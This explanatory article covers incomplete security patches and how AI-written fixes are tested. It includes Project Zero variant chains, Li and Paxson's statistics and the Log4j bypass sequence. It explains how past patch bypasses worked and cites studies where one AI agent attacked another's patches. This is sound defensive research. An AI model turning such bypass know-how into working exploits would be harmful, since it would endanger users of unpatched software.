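# Incomplete Security Fixes and the Testing of AI-Written Patches

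## What a complete security fix is and how one is tested

A security fix, or patch, is a change to a program's code meant to remove a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a mistake in the program that an attacker can use to make it do something it shouldn't, such as reveal another user's files. Programmers now share the work of writing patches with AI agents, which are language models that read a project's files, edit the code and run commands in a loop until they reach a result.

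Security fixes written by people are often incomplete. The programmer blocks the attack described in the report, but an attacker can still use a variation of it. Many of these failures are similar, and they are publicly documented in advisories, follow-up patches and code history. Can they be used to test fixes written by AI? The answer depends on what counts as a good fix, because a patch can look finished and still be wrong in more than one way.

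### From report to advisory

Large open-source projects handle security fixes in a fairly standard way, which the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers* describes. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately, usually with a proof of concept (PoC), a sample input or small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, investigate and accept or reject the report. If they accept it, they request a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue, and agree on a fix on a private mailing list. They show the fix and a draft announcement to the reporter for comment. Then they add the fix to the code, without hinting in the accompanying message that it concerns security, and publish a release.

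The advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and the fix, comes with the release or just after it. Researchers often publish their own advisory the same day, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. Other software that copies or depends on the project, which is called that software's "upstream", still has to adopt the new version.

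The secrecy protects users while the flaw is unfixed. It also means that only the maintainers, the reporter, and perhaps a trusted outside expert look at the fix before it ships.

### Three conditions

Call A the set of all inputs that trigger the flaw, and G the set of all legitimate inputs. A complete fix then meets three conditions:

1. For every input in A, the patched program behaves safely.
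2. For every input in G, the patched program gives the intended result.
3. No input, in either set or outside both, meets a new flaw that the fix brought in.

Each condition has its own kind of failure. If some input in A still works, the fix is incomplete. That input is a variant, meaning a different input or path that reaches the same mistake or a closely related one. A variant that gets around a released fix is a bypass. If an input in G worked before the fix and no longer does, the fix has caused a regression. If the fix closes the reported flaw but adds a new one or lowers protection elsewhere, it is a weakening.

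The two sets can overlap when an ordinary request crashes the program. A fix that rejects that request is safe but still wrong, because the user was entitled to an answer.

Now consider the commonest test, which is to run the PoC against the patched program and see whether the failure has gone. The PoC is a single input p, a member of A. The test therefore examines one member of A and leaves every other member alone. It examines no member of G for the intended result. (Even if p happens to be legitimate as well, the test looks only for the crash and not for a right answer.)

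### A worked example

Suppose a program stores a user's name in a 16-byte buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. Each character takes one byte and one more byte marks the end of the text, so names of up to 15 characters fit. The program never checks the length, so a longer name overwrites the memory past the end of the buffer. Here, G is the set of names of up to 15 characters, and A is the set of all longer names. The PoC is a 40-character name.

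Four programmers each send in a patch that turns away certain lengths:

| Patch rejects | 5 characters | 12 characters | 20 characters | 40 characters (PoC) | Passes PoC-only test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only length 40 | stored | stored | overflows | rejected | yes | no |
| lengths above 32 | stored | stored | overflows | rejected | yes | no |
| lengths above 8 | stored | wrongly rejected | rejected | rejected | yes | no |
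| lengths above 15 | stored | stored | rejected | rejected | yes | yes |

All four patches pass the PoC-only test, but only one is correct. Rejecting only length 40 is a small blocklist fix, which refuses known bad inputs and accepts everything else. Rejecting lengths above 32 blocks more bad inputs but still lets some through. Rejecting lengths above 8 fixes the vulnerability but also rejects valid names of 9 to 15 characters.

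Adding a legitimate name to the test doesn't necessarily help. All four patches still pass with a 5-character name, because all four store it. Names close to the limit are more informative, and a 15-character name and a 16-character name would together expose all three bad patches.

None of the four patches is a weakening, but a fifth could be if it silently cut every long name to its first 15 characters. Nothing would overflow, and every legitimate name would be stored intact. But two long names with the same first 15 characters would be stored as the same name, and if the program used names to decide who may open which account, one user could get into another's account.

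AI-written patches contain both of the errors in the table. *ContraFix* (2026) presents an AI repair system and reports a manual inspection of the system's patches on a standard benchmark. Of the patches that passed the benchmark's own test, 77 were wrong. Among these, 44 were incomplete or fitted to the PoC, and 33 broke legitimate behaviour.

### Coverage and disruption

The distinction between missing bad inputs and harming good ones is older than AI repair. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, gave it a formal shape for software bugs in general. They had noticed that programmers usually rerun the one input that triggered the bug and, if no error appears, move on. They put bad fixes at up to 9% of all bugs in the databases they studied. (In the same year Kim, Sinha and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete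 Bug Fixes*, tackled the "completeness" of fixes for one family of Java bugs.)

Gu and colleagues call the share of A that a fix handles correctly its coverage. The fix's disruption is the set of inputs outside A on which the fixed program departs from its intended behaviour. An ideal fix covers all of A and disrupts no inputs. One fix is better than another if it covers at least the same inputs and disrupts no additional ones. By that rule, rejecting names longer than 32 characters is better than rejecting only names of exactly 40 characters. Rejecting names longer than 32 characters can't be ranked against rejecting names longer than 8, because the first leaves some attacks open and the second turns away real users.

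Fixing one bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, took three attempts over three months, and the first two failed in different ways. The first fix missed one kind of call, and the programmer had left a comment in the code saying they didn't know how to handle it. The second handled every triggering input but failed the project's regression tests. The third handled every triggering input and passed the tests. Gu and colleagues built a prototype that explores program paths close to the original failing one and looks for inputs that still fail after the fix. It detected the gap in Rhino's first fix and in five other bad fixes, although the researchers first had to simplify the code by hand.

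The two measures are not quite enough for security. If the overflow were the only property tested, the patch that cuts long names short would count as ideal, because it covers all of A and harms only inputs inside A, which the definition of disruption excludes. This is a good reason to keep "no new flaw" as a separate condition.

### The available checks

Nobody can try every member of A and G in a real program, so every check relies on sampling or judgement. The checks differ in which of the three conditions they give evidence about.

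Replaying the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit takes the least effort of these tests, and it is necessary because a patch that fails it has not worked. Some flaws appear only on some runs, so *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) replays each PoC ten times. Replay misses variants of the attack. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) reconstructs a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, where the same security rule could still be broken by a separate path after a fix. The remaining flaw later received its own CVE number. Replay can also give a false pass if the patched program fails to build or the test times out, because the attack then doesn't succeed and a poorly written script may record that as a repair.

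*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) opens with incomplete human fixes in three well-known Python projects (PyYAML, Pillow and Django), yet it counts an AI repair as successful when the original proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) stops working. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PoC-only testing inflated AI agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average.

Existing tests are the ones the project already had before the fix. They sample G and are good at catching a patch that breaks a commonly used feature. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and a test can run the changed line without checking its result. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the PoC and passes the functional tests, and warns that a plausible patch may simply have removed an important function. The test setup can also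 fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one early experiment on the PHP language, the patched interpreter helped decide whether its own tests passed.

Maintainer tests are the tests that a project's developers add with their own fix. According to Le and colleagues, developers usually write them to confirm that the fix addresses the root cause, that the changed code still does its job, or that it follows the project's design. These tests tend to use inputs close to the bug, such as the 12- and 20-character names in the buffer example. Because they reflect the maintainer's understanding of the flaw, they probably miss any variant the maintainer missed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) documents official patches that failed to block even the PoC, and a case in which some AI patches happened to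 protect a related path that nobody had known was open. Tests can also reject good patches. An OpenAI audit, described by Wu and colleagues, found tests in a popular benchmark that depended on implementation details absent from the task description, so a valid alternative could fail.

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find failures. To look for variants, a tester starts from the PoC and lets the fuzzer alter it thousands of times. The fuzzer is usually paired with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when the program misuses memory. In the buffer example, this would quickly produce a 20-character name and expose two of the bad patches. But a sanitizer detects only the kinds of failure it is built to detect. It would miss a web application showing one customer another customer's invoice, because that doesn't involve misusing memory.

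Another problem with sanitizers is that they report where the program crashed, while the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the vulnerability possible, may be somewhere else. In a large collection of Linux kernel fixes, 10.3% were outside the directory where the crash occurred (*SoK*, 2026). *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a family of bugs in gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. A fix that limited an oversized value at one crash site could silence the sanitizer while leaving related bugs unfixed. The developers went on to limit the value at its sources, across roughly ten drivers, and later enlarged the storage itself. The fixes came in three batches over four months.

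A more thorough way to look for variants is to have an attacker search for them. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to patch 101 known vulnerabilities and another to attack the patches. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The other 59% do not show that the patches were complete, because an attacker that finds nothing within a fixed budget may have missed an exploit, as Iranmanesh and colleagues note.

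A tester can sample G without writing down the right answers by feeding the same harmless inputs to the program before and after the fix and comparing the outputs. A 12-character name would expose the patch that rejects lengths above 8. But the old program may also have been wrong on some of those inputs, and a good fix should then change the output. Researchers therefore often compare against a reference patch, a fix they treat as correct, though a difference may then reflect only an arbitrary choice in the reference. In a study reported by Wu and colleagues, 260 of 877 AI patches that had passed their tests behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers inspected 77 of those, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

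Human review can assess all three conditions at once, including whether a patch repairs the root cause or only guards the crash site. It also finds differences that automatic checks miss. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex. PoC replay, test suites and fuzzed variants did not distinguish between the two. Experts who judged the patches blind on 144 bugs preferred Kumushi's on 68 and Codex's on 39, and rated the rest equal. Review is slow, though, and reviewers disagree. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each, and all five agreed on only 118.

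Formal proof is the only check that covers every input rather than a sample. A programmer (or an AI model) writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a computer verifies that the code satisfies it. But a patch can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong. For example, "The program never writes past the sixteenth byte" can be proved for the patch that rejects names above 8 characters, but also for a patch that rejects every name.

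This seems to be the usual failure in practice. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attached specifications and proofs to 500 real programming tasks, drawn from general bug reports rather than security flaws. About a quarter of the patches by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still had a counterexample. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of tasks it solved from 85% to 95%. Having it write its own specifications brought no gain. Only 56% of those passed an audit, and the rest failed mostly because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

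A proof also provides no assurance about code it doesn't cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that had undergone formal verification. Nine were in code outside the proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. Another agent ran about 105 million fuzzing executions against it and found no memory flaws in the proved code. It did find one bug in an unverified file parser and another in the programming language's runtime, which is assumed to be correct in every proof in that language.

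## Google Project Zero: attacks that reused bugs already patched

Attackers look for variants too, and the ones they find are good evidence of which fixes were incomplete. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, began tracking attacks that use variants in mid-2019. It studies zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before the public could get a fix. For each one, the researchers try to find the root cause and check whether the same mistake, or a similar one, was already publicly known.

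Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* found that 6 of the 24 zero-days defenders detected that year closely resembled earlier public bugs. Stone (2022) did the same analysis for the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) covers the full year.

| Period | Zero-days detected and disclosed | Variants of earlier bugs | Variants of earlier zero-days |
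|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 2 |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) | 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 8 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. It counts cases where attackers used a flaw, defenders detected the attack, the vendor released a patch, and attackers then used a very similar flaw. In all four cases from the first half of 2022, the original flaw was a zero-day from 2021.

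Some variants in the table did not follow a bad patch. Apple and Microsoft each maintained their own copy of old font code from Adobe. Someone reported a flaw in Microsoft's copy in 2014, and six years later attackers used a very similar flaw in Apple's. No Apple patch had failed, and Stone isn't sure anyone should have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix. Stone also doubts that attackers used one of the six, a Firefox bug, but kept it on the list because Mozilla's advisory marked it as exploited. In 2022, two of the variants were flaws that developers had fixed and later reopened by accident. One was in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, where a 2016 change broke a 2013 fix.

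The share of variants rose between 2020 and 2022, but it's hard to know why. Google gives four possible reasons and thinks the answer is probably a mixture: defenders got better at recognising variants, or at catching attacks that use them, attackers used more of them, or vendors' fixes became less thorough. The counts are also small enough that some of the rise could be chance.

### Internet Explorer: five fixes for one kind of mistake

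The longest chain in the 2020 review concerns JScript, the old JavaScript engine in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. JScript has a garbage collector, a routine that frees memory the running script no longer needs. To do this safely, the collector must track every variable that still refers to a piece of memory, but it didn't track several kinds. A malicious web page could therefore make it free memory that was still in use, which let the attacker corrupt the program.

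Several of the untracked variables were in callbacks, functions that the engine calls during another job, such as sorting a list.

| Vulnerability | Date | What the collector did not track | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | December 2018 | the object that a callback was working on | yes |
| CVE-2019-1367 | September 2019 | the list of arguments to a sorting callback | yes |
| CVE-2019-1429 | November 2019 | the same list, still open after the September patch, and the list in another kind of callback | yes |
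| CVE-2020-0674 | January 2020 | a callback's arguments when the script refers to them by name | yes |
| CVE-2020-0968 | April 2020 | temporary values that the engine creates during a calculation | Microsoft first said yes, then no |

The proof-of-concept exploit for the flaw still worked after users installed the September 2019 patch. Rerunning the exploit against the patched software would have shown that the fix had failed.

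The November patch closed that gap and extended the protection to another kind of callback, but it left out arguments that a script refers to by name, which sit right beside the list Microsoft had just fixed. Replaying the old PoC would not have exposed this omission, because that PoC used the list. Listing every place where JScript keeps a variable and checking each one against the garbage collector could have exposed it. Fuzzing might also have worked, since the attack on named arguments altered the earlier one only slightly and caused the kind of memory error that sanitizers detect.

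The next fix covered named arguments but not temporary values, which Microsoft patched in April 2020. Each patch added one more kind of variable to those the collector tracked. This is like rejecting one more bad length in the buffer example without working out the limit.

Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers and spyware companies, attributed the first four exploits to a single attacker. The attacker used the same exploitation method every time, and so could reuse most of the work from one zero-day to the next. Stone argues that a comprehensive fix in 2018 would have forced the attacker to work harder or find a different flaw.

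### Chromium: one branch, then one function

The second chain comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its code is public, so anyone can see exactly what each fix changed. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2022-1096* traces the flaw to how Chromium's JavaScript engine, V8, sets a property on certain objects in a web page.

V8 first checks whether the object already has a property of that name. A piece of code called an interceptor then runs, and it can let the page's own script run too. That script may add the property. V8 doesn't repeat the check when it resumes, so it adds the property a second time, which corrupts the object. Attackers used the corrupted object to run their own code in the browser.

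An object can own a property directly or inherit it from another object, and V8 handled the two cases in separate branches of one function. In 2021, attackers exploited the inherited case (CVE-2021-30551). The developers fixed it by adding a step after the interceptor to handle any changes the script had made, but they added the step only to the inherited branch. In 2022, attackers exploited the other branch (CVE-2022-1096). Project Zero thinks the attackers probably found this flaw by studying the earlier one, since anyone reading the 2021 patch could see that it covered only one branch of an "if/else".

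The patch of 25 March 2022 moved the new step so that it covered both branches. But V8 uses another function when a script defines a property through a special command rather than by ordinary assignment, and that function had the same problem. According to Wiz's *CVE-2022-1232*, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero found the gap on 30 March, and it became public on 4 April with its own CVE number. This time a defender seems to have found the gap before attackers used it, because CVE-2022-1232 isn't among the 17 exploited variants that Google lists for 2022.

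Both incomplete fixes would probably have passed PoC replay, because each closed the path that the known attack took. A reviewer could have found the 2021 gap just by reading the whole function and asking why only one branch had the new step. The 2022 gap was harder to see, because the code at fault was in a function that the patch didn't touch. To find it, a reviewer would have had to start from the root cause (V8 doesn't check again after the page's script has run) and search for every other place where the same thing happens.

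### Checks in the wrong place, and a fix that added a flaw

FreeType, a font library that Chrome uses, reads the width and height of images stored inside fonts. The font file stores these as 32-bit numbers, but FreeType shortened them to 16 bits, which can turn a very large number into a small one. After a Project Zero researcher reported an overflow in this code in 2014, the developers added a size limit. They applied it to the shortened numbers, but a later step still used the originals. An image could therefore pass the check and still overflow the memory set aside for it, and attackers exploited this in 2020. The developers then moved the same check a few lines earlier, before the shortening. Testers could have caught the problem in 2014 by trying images just above and far above the limit, provided they set the sizes in the file itself.

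A similar misjudgement affected Apple's iPhone software in 2022. Stone reports that a fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

In Windows, a helper program for printing let an attacker who already controlled Internet Explorer copy memory to and from addresses of their choice inside a more privileged program. Microsoft's June 2020 patch made the helper accept offsets (distances from a starting point) instead of raw addresses. The attacker could still choose the offsets, so in Stone's analysis the patch changed how to trigger the flaw but did not remove it. The old PoC sent raw addresses and would presumably have stopped working, so the patch would have passed a PoC-only test even though the attacker could still do almost everything they could before. Microsoft learned of the gap in September 2020, and its January 2021 patch checks that every copy stays inside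 the message that requested it.

Two outside researchers reported a flaw in how Chrome's V8 engine works out the type of a loop's counter, and the developers patched it in November 2019. Three months later Glazunov discovered that attackers had been using the flaw, examined the patch more closely and realised that it didn't cover every path. The developers then wrote a more cautious patch, which introduced another vulnerability. Replaying the old attacks could not have revealed this weakening.

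Stone calls a patch complete when it is correct, meaning it allows no further exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive, meaning it applies everywhere the fix is needed. This definition concerns only attacks, so a patch that causes a regression could still count as complete.

### Counting all fixes

Project Zero worked back from attacks to fixes, while *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) started with the fixes. Frank Li and Vern Paxson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. They found these changes through the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which often links a CVE to the change that fixed it.

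To find fixes that needed more work, Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE or the original fix. They found 682 CVEs with more than one change (by coincidence, the same as the number of projects). For 242 of these, all the changes arrived within 24 hours, so they treated the changes as a single fix. That left 440 CVEs, or 14.2% of the total.

They then picked 50 of the 440 at random and read them:

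- In 26, the original fix was incomplete.
- In 17, the original fix introduced new errors. Four of these were among the 26 incomplete ones.
- In 11, the later changes were harmless, such as added tests or documentation.

Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete (52% of 14.2%) and about 5% did some harm (34% of 14.2%). They call the harmful fixes "regressive", a term that covers any new error and so includes both regressions and weakenings.

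The estimates are rough and probably too low. With only 50 cases read, sampling error alone means the incomplete share could be anywhere from about 5% to 9%. The method misses a fix if nobody noticed the gap, or if the programmer who closed it didn't mention the original fix. Some of the newer fixes were also too recent for anyone to have found their faults. Faults took a long time to correct, with a median of about six months for an incomplete fix and about one month for a regressive one. That difference makes sense, since users complain when a feature breaks, but an attacker who finds a gap has reason to keep quiet.

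A third set of figures comes from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerability reports from independent researchers and passes them to the vendors. Its head, Brian Gorenc, said in August 2022 that patch quality had been falling for several years. ZDI normally gives a vendor 120 days before it publishes a flaw. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) cut this to 30, 60 or 90 days for flaws that result from a failed patch, depending on how severe the flaw is and how much protection the patch gives.

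Soon after Gorenc's announcement, which gave no failure rate, his colleague Dustin Childs told a reporter that 10% to 20% of the bugs ZDI buys "are the result of faulty or otherwise incomplete patches" (Hurley, 2022). One example in the pair's conference slides, *Calculating Risk in the Era of Obscurity* (2022), is a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that took three patches to fix.

ZDI's parent company, Trend Micro (2022), argues that a failed patch is riskier than no patch because customers believe they are safe. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a patch that stops the known attack protects people from anyone who has only that attack. The claim is more plausible for a patch that barely works, because attackers can also learn from the release where the flaw is. Gorenc told TechTarget that researchers sometimes offer ZDI a way around a patch within hours of its release.

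### Why 41%, 7% and 10–20% can all be right

These figures are shares of different things, so they can differ without conflicting. Project Zero's 41% is a share of detected zero-day attacks, Li and Paxson's 7% is a share of fixes, and ZDI's 10% to 20% is a share of the bugs it bought.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that software makers release 10,000 security fixes in a year and that 700 of them are incomplete. Attackers exploit 40 zero-days, and 16 of those get around one of the incomplete fixes. Then:

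- 16 of 40 attacks, or 40%, used a variant.
- 700 of 10,000 fixes, or 7%, were incomplete.
- 16 of 10,000 fixes, or 0.16%, were incomplete in a way that attackers are known to have used.

If 3,000 of the fixes were incomplete and attackers still used only 16 of the gaps, the figure would remain 40%. A count of attacks can't show how many fixes are incomplete, because it leaves out the ones nobody attacked.

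Attackers also have a reason to look for variants of known bugs, which are easy to find because the earlier report and the patch show where in the code to search. Variants therefore probably make up a larger share of attacks than of flaws in general. The researchers who sell to ZDI have the same incentive. Project Zero's cases are also mostly in browsers, phones and Windows, while Li and Paxson's sample covers a broad range of open-source projects, many of which serious attackers may never have examined.

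These numbers don't give the chance that a particular fix is broken. Li and Paxson's figure comes closest, but it averages over very different projects, covers only fixes made before 2017, and counts only faults that somebody later found and recorded. A one-line correction to a length check surely doesn't carry the same risk as a change to the internals of a JavaScript engine.

The Project Zero chains are good material for testing AI-written fixes because each includes a fix that seemed complete and a variant that got past it. But they are hard cases that attackers selected. An AI system that failed on 40% of them might still do better than human programmers on ordinary bugs, and the only way to tell would be to have both fix the same ones.

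### Project Zero's advice, and the end of the variant count

Stone recommends several kinds of analysis to vendors, starting with root-cause analysis. Variant analysis means searching the code for the same pattern, auditing the affected component or changing the fuzzer so that it finds what it missed before. Patch analysis means comparing the proposed fix with the root cause and looking for ways around it. (Stone also recommends studying the attackers' general techniques, so that vendors can block a technique as well as the single bug.)

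Finding the root cause comes first, because it's difficult to search for variants or judge a patch without knowing it. Stone would also like vendors to show the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, as the Apache process already requires. That person often understands the flaw better than anyone else. Otherwise, outsiders have to take the released patch apart to find the gap. Stone thinks researchers are partly to blame, because they often report a bug and never look at how the vendor fixed it.

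All this takes time, and users are exposed while they wait. Stone accepts that speed and completeness can conflict. Childs puts more weight on companies' priorities, and told Hurley that they would rather have their engineers build the next version than maintain the last one.

Google seems to have stopped publishing the share of zero-days that are variants of earlier bugs, which would help show whether fixes have improved since 2022. In 2023 the zero-day work moved from Project Zero to the Threat Analysis Group, and Google then merged its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it had bought. The merged records put the 2022 total at 62 zero-days instead of 41 (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, *We're All in this Together*, 2024), so the old variant share of 41% can't simply be carried into the new series. The review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues,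 2026), sorts 90 zero-days by product, vendor, type of flaw and attacker, but doesn't count variants.

Google's next report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September 2026, covers January to August of that year. Greig (2026), writing about it in The Record, says that 141 vulnerabilities were disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but does not say how many were variants. Google attributes the increase mainly to rapid attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Its researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches, and they think it may now be easier to turn a published patch into an attack than to discover a new flaw. If so, attackers will also find the gaps in incomplete patches sooner.

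## Log4j, December 2021: four releases to close one flaw

Most of the Project Zero cases took place over months or years. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, an open-source library, published four security releases in under three weeks, while attackers scanned the internet for programs that used it.

Java programs use Log4j to write logs, which are records of what a program does. For example, a website might log the name of every user who fails to sign in. Log entries can include lookups, which are placeholders that Log4j replaces with values such as the date. In July 2013 the maintainers accepted a contributor's patch that added lookups through JNDI, Java's standard way of finding data and objects by name. JNDI can fetch them from other computers.

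Log4j searched the whole log message for lookups, including text from users. An attacker could so put a lookup in a name or another logged field, and Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, treats this as two bugs: Log4j evaluated text from users as lookups, and it let JNDI load code from any server. Apache needed several releases to deal with both.

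### One library in thousands of products

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the episode. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports 28.6 million downloads of Log4j between August and November 2021. By mid-December, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. Many of those projects were parts of larger products, so a company could run Log4j without knowing it, and Apache had no list of users to warn.

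Each vendor had to adopt the new Log4j release, and each customer then had to install the vendor's update. When Apache replaced a release, vendors and customers had to repeat these steps. Ubuntu, a version of Linux that packages Log4j for its users, lists the four flaws under separate dates between 10 and 28 December.

| Release | Date in Apache's notes | Vulnerability (date public) | Kind of flaw | Apache's severity rating (out of 10) |
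|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 6 December | CVE-2021-44228 (10 December) | the original flaw | 10.0 |
| 2.16.0 | 13 December | CVE-2021-45046 (14 December) | bypass of the first fix | 3.7, later 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | 17 December | CVE-2021-45105 (18 December) | related crash | 5.9 |
| 2.17.1 | 27 December | CVE-2021-44832 (28 December) | needs control of the configuration | 6.6 |

The maintainers released Log4j 2.15.0 to the public on 10 December. Apache's *Release notes* give the date as 6 December, which is when they tagged a release candidate, a near-final version for testing.

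### 2.15.0 and its bypass

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November, with a proof of concept. Apache judged that secrecy would be impractical for such a widely used library, and its developers discussed the fix on public pages from 29 November. On 9 December a security company called BoundaryX posted about the flaw on the Chinese network WeChat. The Cyber Safety Review Board thinks someone may have discovered the flaw by examining the release candidate, but couldn't confirm this. Reports of attacks followed, and Apache released the fix earlier than planned.

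Version 2.15.0 made two main changes, which Apache described in its announcement. Log4j stopped evaluating lookups in log messages by default, although users could switch this back on. It also limited the protocols JNDI lookups could use, the servers they could contact and the types of data they could load. By default, these lookups could contact only the machine running Log4j.

Log4j 2.15.0 left a gap in its handling of the layout, a template that sets what each log line contains. An administrator can configure the layout to insert details of the current request, such as the user's login name, from a store called the thread context map. If the layout used a lookup to insert such a value, that version still evaluated any further lookup inside it. An attacker who controlled the value could therefore reach JNDI again. The attack required a non-default layout.

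Apache's first advisory, preserved by Openwall (2021), rated the gap 3.7 and described it as a way to crash or block a program. Researchers then also got around the server limit, which had seemed to rule out anything worse. According to *CVE-2021-45046* (Bechler, 2021), Alvaro Muñoz found that two pieces of Java code could interpret the same address differently. An address could look local to the code that checked it but still connect JNDI to another machine. Apache raised the rating to 9.0 after researchers had run their own code remotely on macOS and three versions of Linux.

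This is a true bypass. It required both the layout gap, which gave an attacker access to JNDI, and the faulty address check, which let JNDI reach the attacker's server.

### 2.16.0 and the crash that remained

In 2.16.0, the maintainers removed lookups in log messages and switched JNDI off by default. Administrators could switch JNDI back on, but Apache advised against it because 2.16.0 still allowed connections through LDAP, the protocol used in the original attack. Apache's parallel release for Java 7 removed LDAP support.

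Log4j still evaluated lookups inside context values when the layout used a lookup to insert them. With JNDI off, an attacker could no longer load code this way, but a lookup that referred to itself could make Log4j repeat the same step until the program crashed. This flaw, CVE-2021-45105, required the same kind of unusual layout as before.

The crash had the same root cause as the layout gap, which was that Log4j evaluated text from users as lookups. If the maintainers had stopped that in 2.16.0, they wouldn't have needed another release four days later. The crash didn't let anyone run code, so it wasn't a bypass of the first fix in the way that CVE-2021-45046 was. It was also older than the JNDI feature, since Apache lists it as affecting versions back to the first alpha release of Log4j 2.

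Version 2.17.0 did stop it, by evaluating lookups inside other lookups only when they come from the configuration, which administrators control. The maintainers also removed LDAP support and replaced the single JNDI switch with three, so turning on one feature no longer turned on the others.

### 2.17.1: a flaw that needs control of the configuration

The last flaw was in Log4j's JDBC appender, which writes logs to a database. An attacker who could edit the logging configuration could make the appender load code through JNDI. The appender used its own code to call JNDI, so the limits added elsewhere did not apply to it. In 2.17.1, the maintainers moved it to the shared JNDI code, restricted the protocol and turned off its use of JNDI by default.

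This resembles the Chromium case, where the developers fixed one function but a second had the same problem. The danger is much smaller here, though, because an outsider can't normally edit a program's logging configuration. Carnegie Mellon University's *Apache Log4j (Java) Remote Code Execution 0-Day Flaw, Log4Shell* (2021) calls the two flaws that let outsiders run code "urgent" and the crash "significant", and lists attacks that need an insider separately.

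Apache has since specified which attackers its logging libraries must withstand, and it excludes anyone who can edit the configuration, so a report like this one would probably not count as a vulnerability today. Only CVE-2021-45046 is therefore clear evidence that the first patch failed, and counting all four releases as failed fixes would exaggerate the problem.

The records also conflict on which release contains the last fix. In October 2026, Apache's *Security* page listed 2.17.0 as the fix for CVE-2021-44832. The release notes, an older copy of the security page and Apache's December 2021 announcement all give 2.17.1, which is almost certainly right. Anyone building a test from the current page alone could label a vulnerable version as fixed.

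### Restricting a feature or removing it

Across these releases, the maintainers first restricted JNDI, a dangerous feature, then disabled it by default and limited what it could do when enabled.

| Release | Lookups in log messages | JNDI lookups | Lookups inside context values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14.1 | on | on, any server | evaluated |
| 2.15.0 | off by default | on, local machine only by default | evaluated |
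| 2.16.0 | removed | off by default, LDAP allowed if on | evaluated |
| 2.17.0 | removed | off by default, no LDAP | not evaluated |

A restriction works only if the program handles every request correctly, so Log4j 2.15.0 had to read each address exactly as JNDI would. The limit on data types had a similar weakness. A commenter on Apache's bug tracker pointed out that Log4j relied on the type the sender declared, which could be false. A contributor, jyemin, proposed comparing the declared type with the actual data, which would have fixed that check but left the feature on. GitHub Security Lab found that attackers could get around both the server limit and the data limit.

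The server limit was an allowlist that accepted only the local machine and any servers an administrator had listed. Allowlists are usually safer than blocklists, but this one failed because the code that checked an address interpreted it differently from the code that opened the connection.

Removing a feature means developers don't have to get any of these decisions right, but it can break legitimate uses. OneHippo reports that its content management product used a harmless JNDI lookup to sort log entries by application. After 2.16.0, its developers had to write a workaround that called JNDI directly. In the first section's terms, the restriction left part of A open and the default change broke part of G.

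Switching a feature off by default protects everyone who doesn't need it, but those who do must switch it back on and accept any remaining risk. In 2.16.0, an administrator who enabled JNDI for one component also re-enabled LDAP connections.

### Testing more than the default configuration

A tester who replayed the original PoC against 2.15.0 in its default configuration would have concluded that the fix worked. To find the layout gap, the tester had to change the layout and put the PoC's text in the context map instead of the message. A harmless lookup would have been enough to reveal the gap. If Log4j replaced the lookup with a value instead of printing it unchanged, it was still evaluating text from users.

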